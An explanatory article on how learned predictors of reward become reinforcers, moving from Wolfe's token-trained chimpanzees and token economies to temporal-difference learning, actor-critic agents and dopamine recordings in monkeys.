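# Primary and secondary reinforcers: how learned estimates of reward come to steer people and machines

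## What is the difference between a primary and a secondary reinforcer?

A reinforcer is an event that changes how likely an animal or a person is to repeat the behaviour that came before it. A primary reinforcer has this effect without learning. For example, food strengthens, and pain weakens, the behaviour that led to it. A secondary reinforcer, or conditioned reinforcer, acquires its effect through learning, by being paired with another reinforcer. Money and praise are common examples.

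A child who touches a hot stove encounters both kinds of signal. The child doesn't have to learn that the pain of the burn is bad. The orange glow of the ring means nothing at first, but after a burn or two the child keeps away from it and may cry when carried close to it, even though nothing hurts at that moment. Pain is the innate signal and the glow is the learned one. Because the glow comes before the pain, the child can use it to avoid being burned.

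The child at the stove learns in two ways. In classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov first studied, one event regularly comes before another whatever the learner does, and the learner starts to react to the first as a sign of the second. The child comes to fear the glow because it comes before pain. In instrumental (or operant) conditioning, the consequence of an act changes how often the learner repeats it, so the burned child stops reaching for the ring. Reinforcement here means the strengthening of an act by its consequence, and punishment means its weakening. Ending something unpleasant can also strengthen an act. The child pulls away faster next time because pulling away stopped the pain. Many psychologists use "reinforcer" only for events that strengthen behaviour and call those that weaken it punishers. In the wider sense, which covers both, pain is a primary reinforcer and the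 glow a secondary one.

An experimenter can test whether a cue has become a secondary reinforcer by withholding the primary one and seeing whether the animal will still work for the cue. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* describes an early version by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who first sounded a click together with food and then used the click to reinforce lever pressing when no food came. Dog trainers who use a clicker rely on the same effect. Rigoli (2025) describes the standard laboratory design in *On the origin of the reward function*. A light repeatedly comes on before food, and the rats later get a lever that only turns on the light. They press it repeatedly. The effect fades if the light never again comes with food, a process psychologists call extinction.

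Cues for bad events have the opposite effect. Rats, for example, avoid a lever that produces a signal they have learned to associate with electric shock. A cue can also affect behavior because it signals that something won't happen. In one experiment that Rigoli cites, pigeons chose between a stimulus that had been paired with food and the same stimulus plus a second one that had been paired with the absence of food. They preferred the first stimulus alone, as if the second had become unpleasant. Rigoli acknowledges that research on such cases is limited.

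### Chimpanzees that worked for poker chips

The classic demonstration of a secondary reinforcer comes from John Wolfe's experiments at the Yale Laboratories of Primate Biology, published in 1936. *Payday for Primates* (1947), an article for general readers in Natural History magazine, describes how Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees to put poker chips into a slot machine that delivered one grape per chip. Before this training, the chips had interested the animals less than toys. Afterwards, they scrambled for the chips and stole them from one another. Wolfe also threw down brass slugs, which fitted the slot but delivered no grapes. At first the chimpanzees grabbed slugs and chips alike, but within a few days they left the slugs on the floor. This rules out the explanation that chimpanzees just like small round objects, or like putting them through slots.

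Wolfe next built a machine with a weighted handle that gave one grape per lift. The chimpanzees worked as readily when he loaded it with chips, but did nothing when he loaded it with slugs. The chimpanzees differed in how long they would wait to spend their chips. Velt, one of the six, stopped working if he had to hold his for an hour, while Moos and Bimba kept going even if they had to wait until the next day. In one ten-minute session, Moos lifted an eighteen-pound handle until he had 185 chips. When Wolfe gave him 30 chips beforehand, he lifted it only 13 times.

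Later Wolfe added other kinds of chips, good for two grapes, a drink of water, or a ride home on his shoulders. When he put a white rat on the floor next to Bula, she seized a ride chip, ran to the door, put the chip in the slot there and jumped on his back.

A magazine chose these anecdotes because they make good stories. DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy*, summarise a more controlled part of Wolfe's work. Three chimpanzees went 16 hours without food or without water, switching every two days, and then chose between chips that bought peanuts and chips that bought water. All three generally chose the chips that suited their current need. The effect was stronger in other animals that had gone 24 hours without one and had already had their fill of the other. So a chip's appeal depended on how much the animal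 wanted what the chip bought, as one would expect if the animal treated it as a means to an end.

It is harder to say what the chimpanzees understood. *Natural History* described the chips as simple symbols and the experiments as evidence of rudimentary symbolic thought. Skinner was unimpressed. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 21*, he explains that he conditioned a rat to behave in a similar way, to show that operant conditioning could explain the performance. The rat's behavior shows that an animal can earn and exchange tokens without sophisticated thought, but it doesn't rule out more complex thinking in the chimpanzees.

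Tokens may also only inform an animal about food, rather than reinforce its behaviour. In *Rats' choices with token stimuli in concurrent variable-interval schedules* (2014), rats could earn tokens, in the form of lights, on either of two levers. In some conditions both levers required three tokens before an exchange for food, but on one of them the lights stayed dark. If the lights had been rewarding, the rats should have favoured the lever that lit them, but they slightly preferred the other one. The study concludes that the lights mainly signalled how near the food was and how much of it would come. Wolfe's work machine cannot settle the question for chimpanzees, because a chip was the only way to get a grape, so an animal that cared only about grapes would also have lifted the handle. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) nevertheless count his experiment, along with later ones, as evidence that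 chimpanzees respond to a token much as they do to the food it stands for.

### Token economies and money

A token economy deliberately uses the same arrangement with people. Staff in a hospital or school choose target behaviours, give out tokens for them (coins, stickers, points on a chart), and let people exchange the tokens for "backup" reinforcers such as sweets, outings or privileges. Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin started the first programme called a token economy in 1961, at a state hospital in Illinois.

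Tokens have practical advantages over the rewards they are exchanged for. A teacher can give one the moment a child does the right thing, and can take it back. Laboratories use tokens with monkeys for similar reasons. In *Inhibitory Control, Shifting, and Working Memory Updating Domains form Cognitive Phenotypes*, each correct choice adds green tokens to a bar on a screen, and the monkey gets water only when the bar is full. The monkey sees at once whether it chose correctly, and the experimenters can study losses as well as gains and adjust the number of trials without changing how much the monkey drinks.

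Token economies seem to work on average, but it is much less clear which version works and why. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on teaching methods for autism and related conditions, cites meta-analyses that report large effects in both general and special-education classrooms. It also cites an evaluation that found the single-case studies too weak in method to justify calling token economies a best practice, and a review in which only 18 of 96 published articles described all the main parts of the procedure well enough for someone else to repeat it.

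Money works the same way on a far larger scale. People work for years to earn banknotes, even though they can't eat them. Experiments on people mostly use small stand-ins. *Placebo hypoalgesia induced by operant conditioning* compared how verbal, social and token-based rewards and punishers affected people's reactions to pain. The tokens partly imitated money, and the social cues partly imitated attention from others. Both could produce placebo hypoalgesia, a reduction in pain without an active treatment. The token result is notable because pain is itself a primary reinforcer.

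Unlike Wolfe's grape chips, money buys nearly everything. Skinner used the term generalised reinforcer for a cue that has been paired with several primary reinforcers. He expected such cues to be stronger and more durable than those paired with only one. A chip that buys only water is useless to an animal that has just drunk, but an animal nearly always has some need, so a chip that serves all its needs should seldom lose its appeal. Skinner's examples included money, school grades and sentences such as "This is very good".

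The argument is plausible, but surprisingly little evidence supports it. Rigoli judges that experiments have given it "at best modest support", citing only Wike's 1966 book on secondary reinforcement. DeFulio and colleagues agree that the older studies found weak and passing effects, and suggest this was because those studies used a brief stimulus that ended before the food arrived. In their own experiment, six pigeons pecked one key to light small lamps, which served as tokens, and another key to exchange them. Green tokens could be exchanged for food, red tokens for water, and white tokens for either. When all the tokens took the same number of pecks to earn, the birds earned more white tokens than red or green ones. When one type took more pecks, they generally earned less of it, and white tokens could substitute for red or green ones.

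This evidence is stronger than Rigoli's verdict suggests, but it doesn't fully support Skinner's claim. Skinner expected the preference because needs change, but in the comparison at equal prices the birds were always short of water and had grain freely available in their home cages, so changing needs can have played little part. Tan and Hackenberg (2015) then measured how hard pigeons would work for each type of token, and found that demand for general tokens was higher than for water tokens but lower than for food tokens. Andrade et al. (2017) still wrote that little was known about the most basic functions of generalised reinforcement. Rigoli suggests instead that a cue gains value by predicting a reward in many different contexts. Money would then matter more to someone who shops in several town markets than to someone who uses only one. Nobody has tested that systematically either.

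### Which human reinforcers are innate?

Rigoli reports that scholars agree that food, water, sexual partners and pain work as incentives for virtually everyone, given the right bodily state, because they relate to basic biological needs. Rigoli also counts addictive drugs as innate rewards because they produce euphoria in virtually all people. Repeated use changes how much a person values these drugs. An innate reinforcer can therefore be bad for the person who seeks it, and experience can alter its strength.

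Psychologists have proposed many needs beyond bodily ones. Abraham Maslow's hierarchy adds safety, belonging, esteem, intellectual stimulation, beauty and the fulfilment of one's talents. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan propose competence, relatedness and autonomy. Rigoli finds good evidence for two broad groups. One is social. In every culture researchers have examined, very young children help others unprompted and seek bonding, shared attention and joint activity with adults. The other is curiosity, since very young children pursue novelty and surprise even when they gain nothing else from it.

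This evidence is weaker than the evidence for pain. A toddler has already had many months of seeing adult faces paired with milk, warmth and relief, and such pairings create secondary reinforcers. Early appearance across many cultures makes an innate motive likely, but it does not rule out learning.

Approval is hard to classify, and Rigoli's paper treats it as both kinds of reinforcer. It lists praise and good grades among Skinner's examples of learned reinforcers, but later describes social approval as an innate reward that could teach a person to value religious services or traditional dress. Both could be partly right. Children have to learn what the words "very good" mean and what a grade is, but a smile or a warm tone of voice might be rewarding without any learning. Evidence that infants seek contact and attention does not show that they are born wanting approval.

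Nobody has a complete list of primary reinforcers. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose trying to infer the brain's reward functions, but they describe many of the proposals in this area as still "in embryonic form".

### Reward and value

The phrase "reward function" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns what to do from numerical feedback. Sutton and Barto (2018) give the usual notation in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook. At each time step $t$, the learner, called an agent, is in a state $S_t$, its present situation, and takes an action $A_t$. It also receives a reward $R_t$, a number that is negative for punishment. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation or outcome. An engineer usually writes that rule for a program, while evolution has supplied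 at least the parts of an animal's rule that concern food and pain.

The value of a state is the total future reward that the agent can expect from it, with later reward counted for less:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that might happen, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for each further step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.8$, ten points count as 10 at the next step, 8 one step later, and 6.4 one step after that.

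In Rigoli's example, a fridge has a reward of 0, a chocolate bar has a reward of 10, and opening the fridge leads to chocolate with probability 0.9. Someone about to open the fridge receives no reward, but the value of that state is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, if nothing after the chocolate matters. One step earlier, at the kitchen door, the value is $0.8 \times 9 = 7.2$. The glow of the stove also brings a reward of zero, but it has a strongly negative value for a child who is about to touch the ring.

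Reward measures how good things are now, while value is a prediction of future reward. The two can have opposite signs, as when an injection hurts but prevents a disease. Value also depends on what the agent will do next. If a child reliably pulls back from the ring, the glow no longer leads to a burn, and its true value rises towards zero.

An agent seldom knows the true value of a state, so it relies on an estimate, which can be out of date. Rigoli describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then let half of them eat their fill and gave both groups a lever that delivered nothing. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When the lever delivered food again, the full rats stopped pressing after a few trials. According to Rigoli, they had only eaten this food while hungry, so they still expected it to be good until they tasted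 it on a full stomach.

Many artificial agents have two learned parts. The actor, or policy, chooses actions. The critic, or value function, estimates the value of the states that the agent reaches, and the actor learns from those estimates. In the stove example, the critic would assign a low value to the glow, and the actor would move the hand. In these terms, a secondary reinforcer seems to be a state that gets no reward from the reward function but a high value from the critic. Rigoli thinks this account is incomplete, because some learned cues seem to enter the reward function itself.

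## How does a predictor of reward come to reinforce behaviour?

A learner has to learn its estimates of value from experience, and the event that would confirm them may come much later. A rat in a maze may turn left half a minute before it finds food, and do a dozen other things in between. When a long series of decisions ends in success, the learner has to work out how much credit each one deserves. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, called this the credit-assignment problem in 1961.

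Psychologists faced this problem much earlier. According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect (1911), an animal becomes more likely to repeat an act in a given situation if satisfaction closely follows it. Some critics couldn't see how a present event could affect a past act, and the problem got harder when experiments showed that animals learn even from delayed rewards. Sutton and Barto describe Clark Hull's 1943 answer, in which an act leaves a trace in the nervous system and a reward can strengthen the act if it arrives before the trace fades. Hull estimated that the trace was gone after 30 to 40 seconds, and he explained learning over longer delays by secondary reinforcement. Cues close to the goal gain reinforcing power first, then the cues just before those, and so on back to the start. A rat that knows the last corner before the food gets some reinforcement as soon as it reaches that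 corner.

Hull had some evidence for this, since delay harmed learning less when the same stimuli regularly filled the gap between act and reward. But his account requires that one learned cue can pass its power to another, and the clearest demonstration of that came from Ivan Pavlov's laboratory.

### Pavlov's black square

Pavlov's assistant first trained a dog to salivate at the sound of a metronome by giving it food after the sound. He then held a black square in front of the dog and started the metronome, but gave no food. After ten such trials, the dog salivated at the sight of the square. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning. The metronome took the place of the food used in the first stage. Using the square to train the dog to respond to another cue would be third-order conditioning. In 1934, Finch and Culler reported reaching the fifth order with a dog that learned to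 pull back its foreleg.

Long chains like that are hard to build. In every trial with the square, the metronome sounds and no food comes, so the dog gradually stops responding to the metronome, which can then no longer condition a response to the square. Experimenters can slow the decline by mixing in some of the original trials with food.

Even so, any theory of learned reinforcement has to explain the black square.

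### Learning from surprise

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the most influential rule for classical conditioning. They mainly wanted to explain a finding called blocking. An experimenter sounds a tone and then blows a puff of air at a rabbit's eye, until the rabbit closes its inner eyelid at the tone. The experimenter then adds a light to the tone and continues the puffs. When the light later comes on alone, the rabbit hardly reacts. Rabbits that never had the tone training easily learn to react to the light. So a cue can regularly come before an event without the animal learning much about it. The first group of rabbits already expected the puff from the tone, so the light added no information.

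Rescorla and Wagner gave each cue a number $V$, its associative strength, which measures how strongly the cue predicts the event. The original rule has separate learning rates for the cue and the event. With the two combined into a single rate $\alpha$, each cue that is present on a trial changes by

$$\Delta V = \alpha \,(R - V_{\text{total}})$$

where $R$ is the strength that the event can support and $V_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The difference in the brackets is a prediction error, or a measure of surprise. In the rabbit experiment, let $R$ be 1. After enough training the tone has a strength of 1, so when the light joins it the error is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the light gains nothing.

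The rule wrongly predicts how the dog responds to the black square. Suppose the metronome has reached a strength of 1, the square starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. On the first trial with both cues no food arrives, so $R$ is 0 and the error is $0 - 1 = -1$. The metronome's strength falls to 0.5, which is reasonable, but the square's falls to $-0.5$. According to the rule, the dog should now take the square as a sign that food won't come, but Pavlov's dog salivated at it. Treating the square as a separate trial doesn't help, because the error is then $0 - 0 = 0$ and the square's strength stays at 0.

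The rule fails here because it works on whole trials. It ignores the order of events within a trial, and only the final event can raise a cue's strength. To explain the square, a rule has to let a cue gain strength from the cue that follows it.

### From a checkers program to temporal differences

Computer scientists drew only partly on psychology in arriving at such a rule. In his 1954 doctoral thesis, Minsky discussed computational models of learning by reward and described a machine he had built from parts meant to resemble the adjustable connections in a brain. Sutton and Barto think he may have been the first to realise that secondary reinforcement could be important for artificial learners.

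Five years later, Arthur Samuel wrote the first working program of this kind, which learned to play checkers. The program gave each position a score for how promising it looked. As it played, it compared the scores of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier score. If a position looked even and the next one looked nearly won, the program raised its score for the first. It could therefore learn from a move long before the game ended. A promising position passed value to the one before it, much as the metronome did to the square.

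Samuel's inspiration seems to have been a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that a chess program might improve by changing its own scoring function. Samuel didn't mention Minsky's thesis or animal learning. Minsky pointed out the connection to secondary reinforcement in the 1961 paper that named the credit-assignment problem. Hardly anyone pursued the connection for the next ten years.

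The revival started with Harry Klopf, who thought that machine learning research had lost sight of agents that want something. He proposed that each neuron works like a small pleasure-seeker, and persuaded the US Air Force to fund a project at the University of Massachusetts to examine the idea. Andrew Barto worked there as a postdoctoral researcher, and Richard Sutton joined as a student. In an interview with both men, *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM), Barto recalls that the hypothesis seemed "kind of a crazy idea" at a time when people treated neurons as logic gates. He and Sutton developed a model of classical conditioning from it, and only later recognised the model's relation to Samuel's program. In 1981 they also found a 1977 paper by Ian Witten that already contained the simplest form of their learning rule.

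*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) finally gave the method a general theory. The paper separates prediction from choosing actions, and uses a weather forecast to show how the method differs from ordinary ones. On Monday a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday. On Tuesday, after new observations, the forecaster raises this to 75%. An ordinary learning method waits until Saturday to correct Monday's forecast, whereas a temporal-difference (TD) method corrects it on Tuesday, because the later forecast is based on better information.

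Learning from a guess can be better than waiting for the true outcome, as Sutton shows with an example from a board game. A player knows from many games that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. The player then reaches a new position, which leads straight to the bad one, but happens to win. A method that learns only from outcomes rates the new position as good, because the only game that included it was a win, while a TD method rates it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses. The guess is more informative here because it draws on many games rather than one. This advantage depends on the guess being a good one, which it often isn't early in learning.

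### The TD error, step by step

The rule in its simplest form needs only two lines. An agent moves from a situation $s$ to a new situation $s'$ and receives a reward $r$ on the way. The TD error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

and the agent then corrects its estimate for the situation it has just left:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha \delta$$

As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The first two terms of the error, $r + \gamma V(s')$, are a fresh estimate of what $s$ was worth, made one step later with more information. The last term is the old estimate. When the values are accurate, the two agree on average and learning stops. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, derives the rule by starting from the equation that true values must satisfy and moving each estimate a little towards satisfying it.

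As an example, suppose an animal sees cue A, then cue B, and then gets food with a reward of 1. Both cues start with a value of 0, no further reward follows the food, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

On the first trial, the step from A to B brings no reward and leads to a cue with no value, so the error is 0 and A's value doesn't change. The step from B to food gives an error of $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, which raises B's value to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from A to B still brings no food, but B now has value, so the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$ and A's value rises to 0.225.

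| Trial | Error at the step from A to B | V(A) afterwards | Error when food arrives | V(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many trials | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

Value spreads backwards from the food, one cue at a time, as Hull had imagined. By the end of training, B and the food no longer produce an error, but the appearance of A still does because no earlier cue predicts it. Neuroscientists later noticed a similar shift in the activity of neurons that release dopamine.

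The rule also gives the black square a positive value. If the metronome has a value of 1 and the square has a value of 0, the step from square to metronome produces an error of $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$, which raises the square's value to 0.45. The Rescorla–Wagner rule put it at $-0.5$ after the same trial. When no food follows, the metronome's value drops to 0.5, and after a few more trials it is too low to maintain the square's value. Sutton and Barto report the same pattern in a fuller simulation, where the first cue's value rises to a peak and then declines, as it also does in animals.

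The TD model might have been built to fit old findings, but it also made a prediction that nobody had tested. The prediction concerns a version of the blocking experiment in which the added light comes on before the tone and stays on with it. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the puff is still fully expected, so the light should gain nothing. Under the TD rule, the tone's arrival is a surprise because the light doesn't predict anything yet, and this surprise raises the light's value. The two cues together then predict too much when the puff arrives, so both lose some strength. The light regains strength each time the tone appears, but the tone does not, so the light should eventually take over most of the tone's strength. Sutton and Barto published an early version of this prediction in 1981. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham confirmed it in an experiment with rabbits in 1987, and wrote that other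 kinds of model have considerable difficulty explaining their data.

This is good evidence that animals learn from changes in prediction within a trial. Sutton and Barto don't claim the model is complete. It needs an extra assumption about how a prediction produces a visible response, and its results depend heavily on how the modeller represents time passing while a cue is on.

### A lever that produces only the cue

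Classical conditioning explains why the animal responds to B. To see why it would work for B, stop the example after the third trial, when B has a value of 0.875, and give the animal a lever that turns on B but delivers no food. Assume it expects nothing at the lever, so that situation has a value of 0. The first press gives an error of

$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.875 - 0 \approx 0.79$$

The animal has received no reward, yet the error is almost as large as a piece of food would have produced. If a positive error strengthens the act that came before it, the animal will press again. In the ACM interview, Barto says that in the animal-learning theory behind the method, "predictors of reward act as reward themselves". The error formula adds $\gamma V(s')$ to $r$, so a given increase in either term raises the error by the same amount.

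When no food then follows B, the error is $0 + 0 - 0.875$, and B's value falls to about 0.44 (extinction). The first press has already raised the value of being at the lever to about 0.39. On the second press, B is worth exactly as much as the animal now expects, so the error is 0. On the third press the error is about $-0.20$, and pressing becomes less likely. A learning rate of 0.5 makes this much faster than in a real animal, but the pattern fits the complaint of DeFulio and colleagues that older experiments on learned reinforcers found only weak and passing effects.

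Food brings its full reward every time, but a predictive cue acts as a reward only when it raises the agent's estimate of future reward, producing a positive prediction error. If the expected reward doesn't come, a negative error follows. An agent with accurate values therefore can't gain by turning the cue on again and again.

How strongly the animal would work for B also depends on $\lambda$ (lambda), a setting between 0 and 1 that Sutton introduced. The two-line rule above corrects only the situation the agent has just left, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. With a higher $\lambda$, each error also corrects earlier situations and acts, by an amount that shrinks with each step back. These fading weights on past events are called eligibility traces, and they resemble the traces in Hull's theory. If $\lambda$ is 1, the negative error after B also corrects the lever press, with a weight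 of 0.9. The press first gains 0.79 and then loses the same amount ($0.9 \times 0.875$). This type of learner credits an act only with the reward that actually followed it, so it ends the episode with no learned reinforcement from B.

Sutton proves a more general version of this. The error of a forecast against the final outcome equals the sum of the later changes in the forecast. If it rains on Saturday, the weather forecaster's 50% on Monday was 50 points too low, and the revisions from Monday to Saturday also add up to 50 points. When $\lambda = 1$ and predictions are a weighted sum of the observations, a TD method therefore makes the same total changes to the weights over a whole sequence as the Widrow–Hoff rule, a standard method that waits for the outcome and is essentially the same as the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Secondary reinforcement comes from the other end of the scale, near $\lambda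 = 0$, where the learner relies on its own predictions before it knows the outcome.

### One error, two learners

The TD rule produces values, but an agent also needs a way to choose actions. An agent that can foresee where each action leads could pick the one whose result has the highest value, as the agents Jensen describes do. Sutton and Barto's actor–critic design, which they first tried on balancing a pole on a moving cart, doesn't need this foresight. The critic learns values by the TD rule. The actor holds a preference for each action in each situation, and the same error $\delta$ changes those preferences.

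At the lever, let $p$ be the probability that the actor presses. It depends on a preference $h$ through $p = 1/(1 + e^{-h})$, so that $h = 0$ means an even chance. After a press, one common rule changes the preference by

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \delta (1 - p)$$

and after a decision not to press it changes by $-\alpha\delta p$. Starting from $p = 0.5$, the first press and its error of 0.79 raise $h$ to about 0.20 and the chance of pressing to about 55%. The factor $1 - p$ makes the change larger for an act that the actor seldom chooses and tiny for one that it nearly always chooses.

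The critic uses the error to correct its forecasts, which brings errors closer to zero, while the actor uses it to evaluate the last action and learns to favour actions that produce positive errors. Sutton and Barto point out that the mathematical difference between the two learning rules is small. The critic's correction depends only on the situation the agent was in, while the actor's also depends on what the agent did there.

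The critic receives the reward but has no direct access to the chosen action. The actor learns about food or pain only through the error, which combines the reward with changes in the critic's estimates. An actor trained by a poor critic will therefore learn to do whatever the critic overrates, at least until the critic's estimates improve. Some methods for training language models also use a critic and depend on it in the same way.

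The critic also has to update its estimates as the actor's behaviour changes. Jensen shows this with a small simulated world in which an agent loses 100 points if it walks off a cliff, gains 50 at the goal and loses 1 for any other step. For an agent that moves at random, squares beside the cliff have a low value even when the goal is near, because the agent often falls. For an agent that has learned the best route, all squares have a high value, including those beside the cliff. As the actor improves, the critic's old estimates become too low, and the resulting errors lead to further learning in both.

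In the podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked how an artificial agent could learn to pursue a goal like founding a company, where the reward might come once in ten years. Sutton replied that TD learning already does this on a smaller scale. A chess player wants to win, but has to learn from events earlier in the game, such as taking an opponent's piece. The capture raises the player's value function because a win now looks more likely, and this rise immediately reinforces the move. Similarly, a founder who makes progress comes to believe that success is more likely, and this belief rewards the steps along the way.

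In the chess example, a capture is valuable only if it helps win the game. Sutton mentions elsewhere in the interview that the program AlphaZero readily gives up pieces for a better position and waits a long time for the benefit. A critic that predicts winning allows such sacrifices. If the programmer had rewarded each capture instead, the agent might have held on to its pieces and lost.

The start-up is a harder case than Sutton's answer suggests. A chess program can play millions of games, so its critic has been trained on many positions like the present one. Few people start more than a handful of companies, so they can't repeat the same sequence until value spreads back from the payoff, as it did from food to B to A. Their sense of progress has to come from other experience, their own or other people's, that is similar enough to the present situation. Sutton says in the same interview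 that current methods are poor at applying what an agent has learned to new situations, and that researchers have few automated techniques for improving this. TD learning explains how a belief about progress can reinforce a step, but it doesn't explain how a founder comes to have a reliable belief.

### Does the cue strengthen the act or point the way?

Psychologists who study choice have other explanations for why animals work for cues. The best supported is Edmund Fantino's 1969 delay reduction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the more a cue's appearance shortens the wait for food, compared with the average wait, the more strongly the cue reinforces behaviour.

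Experiments on the hypothesis usually give a pigeon two keys. Pecking either key now and then changes its colour, and after a further delay the bird gets food. Let $T$ be the average time from the start of the choice to the food, and let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the average times from each colour change to the food. In the original version, the share of pecks on key A should be

$$\frac{T - t_A}{(T - t_A) + (T - t_B)}$$

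If the colour on key A signals food in 10 seconds, the colour on key B signals food in 30 seconds, and $T$ is 50 seconds, then A saves 40 seconds and B saves 20. The formula therefore predicts that the bird will give A two thirds of its pecks. If a longer choice phase raises $T$ to 320 seconds, the savings are 310 and 290 seconds, and the predicted share for A falls to about 52%. Squires and Fantino revised the formula in 1971 to include how often each key produces food, because the original predicted equal pecking whenever the two final delays were equal, even if one key reached its colour change much sooner.

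Delay reduction and TD learning both compare what the animal can expect when a cue appears with what it could expect just before. They also give similar figures in a rough comparison. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 per second, the average wait is treated as fixed, and the share of pecks follows the size of the TD errors, key A gets about 69% of pecks when $T$ is 50 seconds and 55% when it is 320. The delay reduction figures were 67% and 52%. It would be hard to tell the two accounts apart with an experiment that only lengthens the choice phase.

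A better test would stretch every interval by the same factor. If all the times in the first case become ten times as long, delay reduction still predicts that A gets two thirds of the pecks, since only the ratios matter. With the same $\gamma$, the TD share rises to about 89%, because 300 seconds of discounting leaves the cue on key B with hardly any value. A defender of TD learning could reply that animals adjust their discounting to the pace of events, which would bring the two predictions close again. Fantino's formula describes how an experienced bird divides its pecks but doesn't explain how the bird learned to do so, and the TD account adds a rule for that learning.

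Timothy Shahan's objection applies to both accounts. In his view, a cue works as a signpost from which the animal learns where and when food is likely, and the animal acts on that information because it wants the food. The cue doesn't strengthen the act that produced it. In the worked example, food has regularly followed B, so a hungry animal presses the lever that brings B. When B keeps coming without food, the animal learns that B is unreliable and stops pressing. The signpost and TD accounts therefore both predict pressing and extinction.

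The experiment with rats and token lights is only weak evidence against TD learning, though it seems to favour Shahan, because the rats slightly preferred the lever whose lights stayed dark. If both levers lead to the same food after the same effort, they have the same value, however many lights come on along the way. The lights can raise the forecast earlier without raising the total reward. A TD learner with accurate values should therefore have no preference. The rats' slight preference for the dark lever is hard for TD learning to explain, but a strong preference would be harder.

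The rabbit experiments show that a cue can gain predictive strength from a later cue. Kehoe found another instance in 1982. When he filled the gap between an early cue and the air puff with a second cue, the rabbits learned more about the early one. This is hard to explain unless prediction passes backwards from cue to cue. The results support the critic's half of the account, but they too leave open whether a rise in prediction strengthens a freely chosen act, because closing an eyelid is a reflex and the puff came whatever the rabbit did.

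Psychologists use a devaluation test to distinguish an act that has merely been strengthened from one based on knowledge of its outcome. Suppose an animal has learned to press a lever for a cue that predicts food, and then discovers, away from the lever, that the food has become worthless. An animal that presses because the cue predicts food should stop at its next opportunity. An actor of the kind described above would keep its preference for pressing until further presses produced new prediction errors. Results may differ between animals and between stages of training, since one animal could learn in both ways. Sutton told Communications of the ACM that researchers on artificial agents had a similar dispute in the 1990s, about whether agents should plan with a model of the world or learn without one. He said that by the end of the decade he and his colleagues had decided that an agent should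 do both at once.

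## Does the brain learn in this way?

In the example with cue A, cue B and food, training moved the TD error from the food to the first cue. Wolfram Schultz, a physiologist at the University of Fribourg, recorded a very similar shift in monkeys. He measured the activity of single neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that affects how other neurons respond and how their connections change. These neurons are in two areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra. Their fibres reach the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions.

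*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews earlier evidence linking dopamine with reward. Rats press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways electrically, often choosing this over food or sex. Animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for food. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects. These findings are consistent with dopamine simply accompanying reward, but Schultz's recordings suggested a more specific role.

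### Bursts and dips in monkeys

In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Before training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light. The neurons now fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice, although the monkey still drank it. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired well below their usual rate when the juice was due. Nothing in the room marked that moment, which came more than a second after the light, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of the time.

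Schultz, Dayan and Montague matched each of these patterns to the TD error. For example, suppose the juice gives a reward of 1 and comes one step after the light, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The monkey can't tell when the next light will come, so the situation before the light has a value of about 0. After training, the light has a value of 1.

| Event | TD error | Firing of dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
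| Juice, before training | $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$ | Burst |
| Light, after training | $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$ | Burst |
| Juice, after training | $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$ | No change |
| No juice when it is due | $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$ | Dip |

Simpler explanations fail on at least one row of the table. If the neurons responded to reward itself, they would keep firing at the juice. If their activity tracked value, it would stay high from the light until the juice, because the animal expects juice throughout. The burst at the juice also came back when an experimenter delivered the juice half a second early or late, and late juice produced a dip at the usual time as well.

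The 1997 paper also includes a full simulation with two cues before the reward, and it reproduces all these patterns. The model needs a separate signal for every moment since a cue came on, each with its own adjustable weight. The three researchers acknowledged that "virtually nothing" was known about how a brain might keep such a record, and later critics focused on the assumption that it does.

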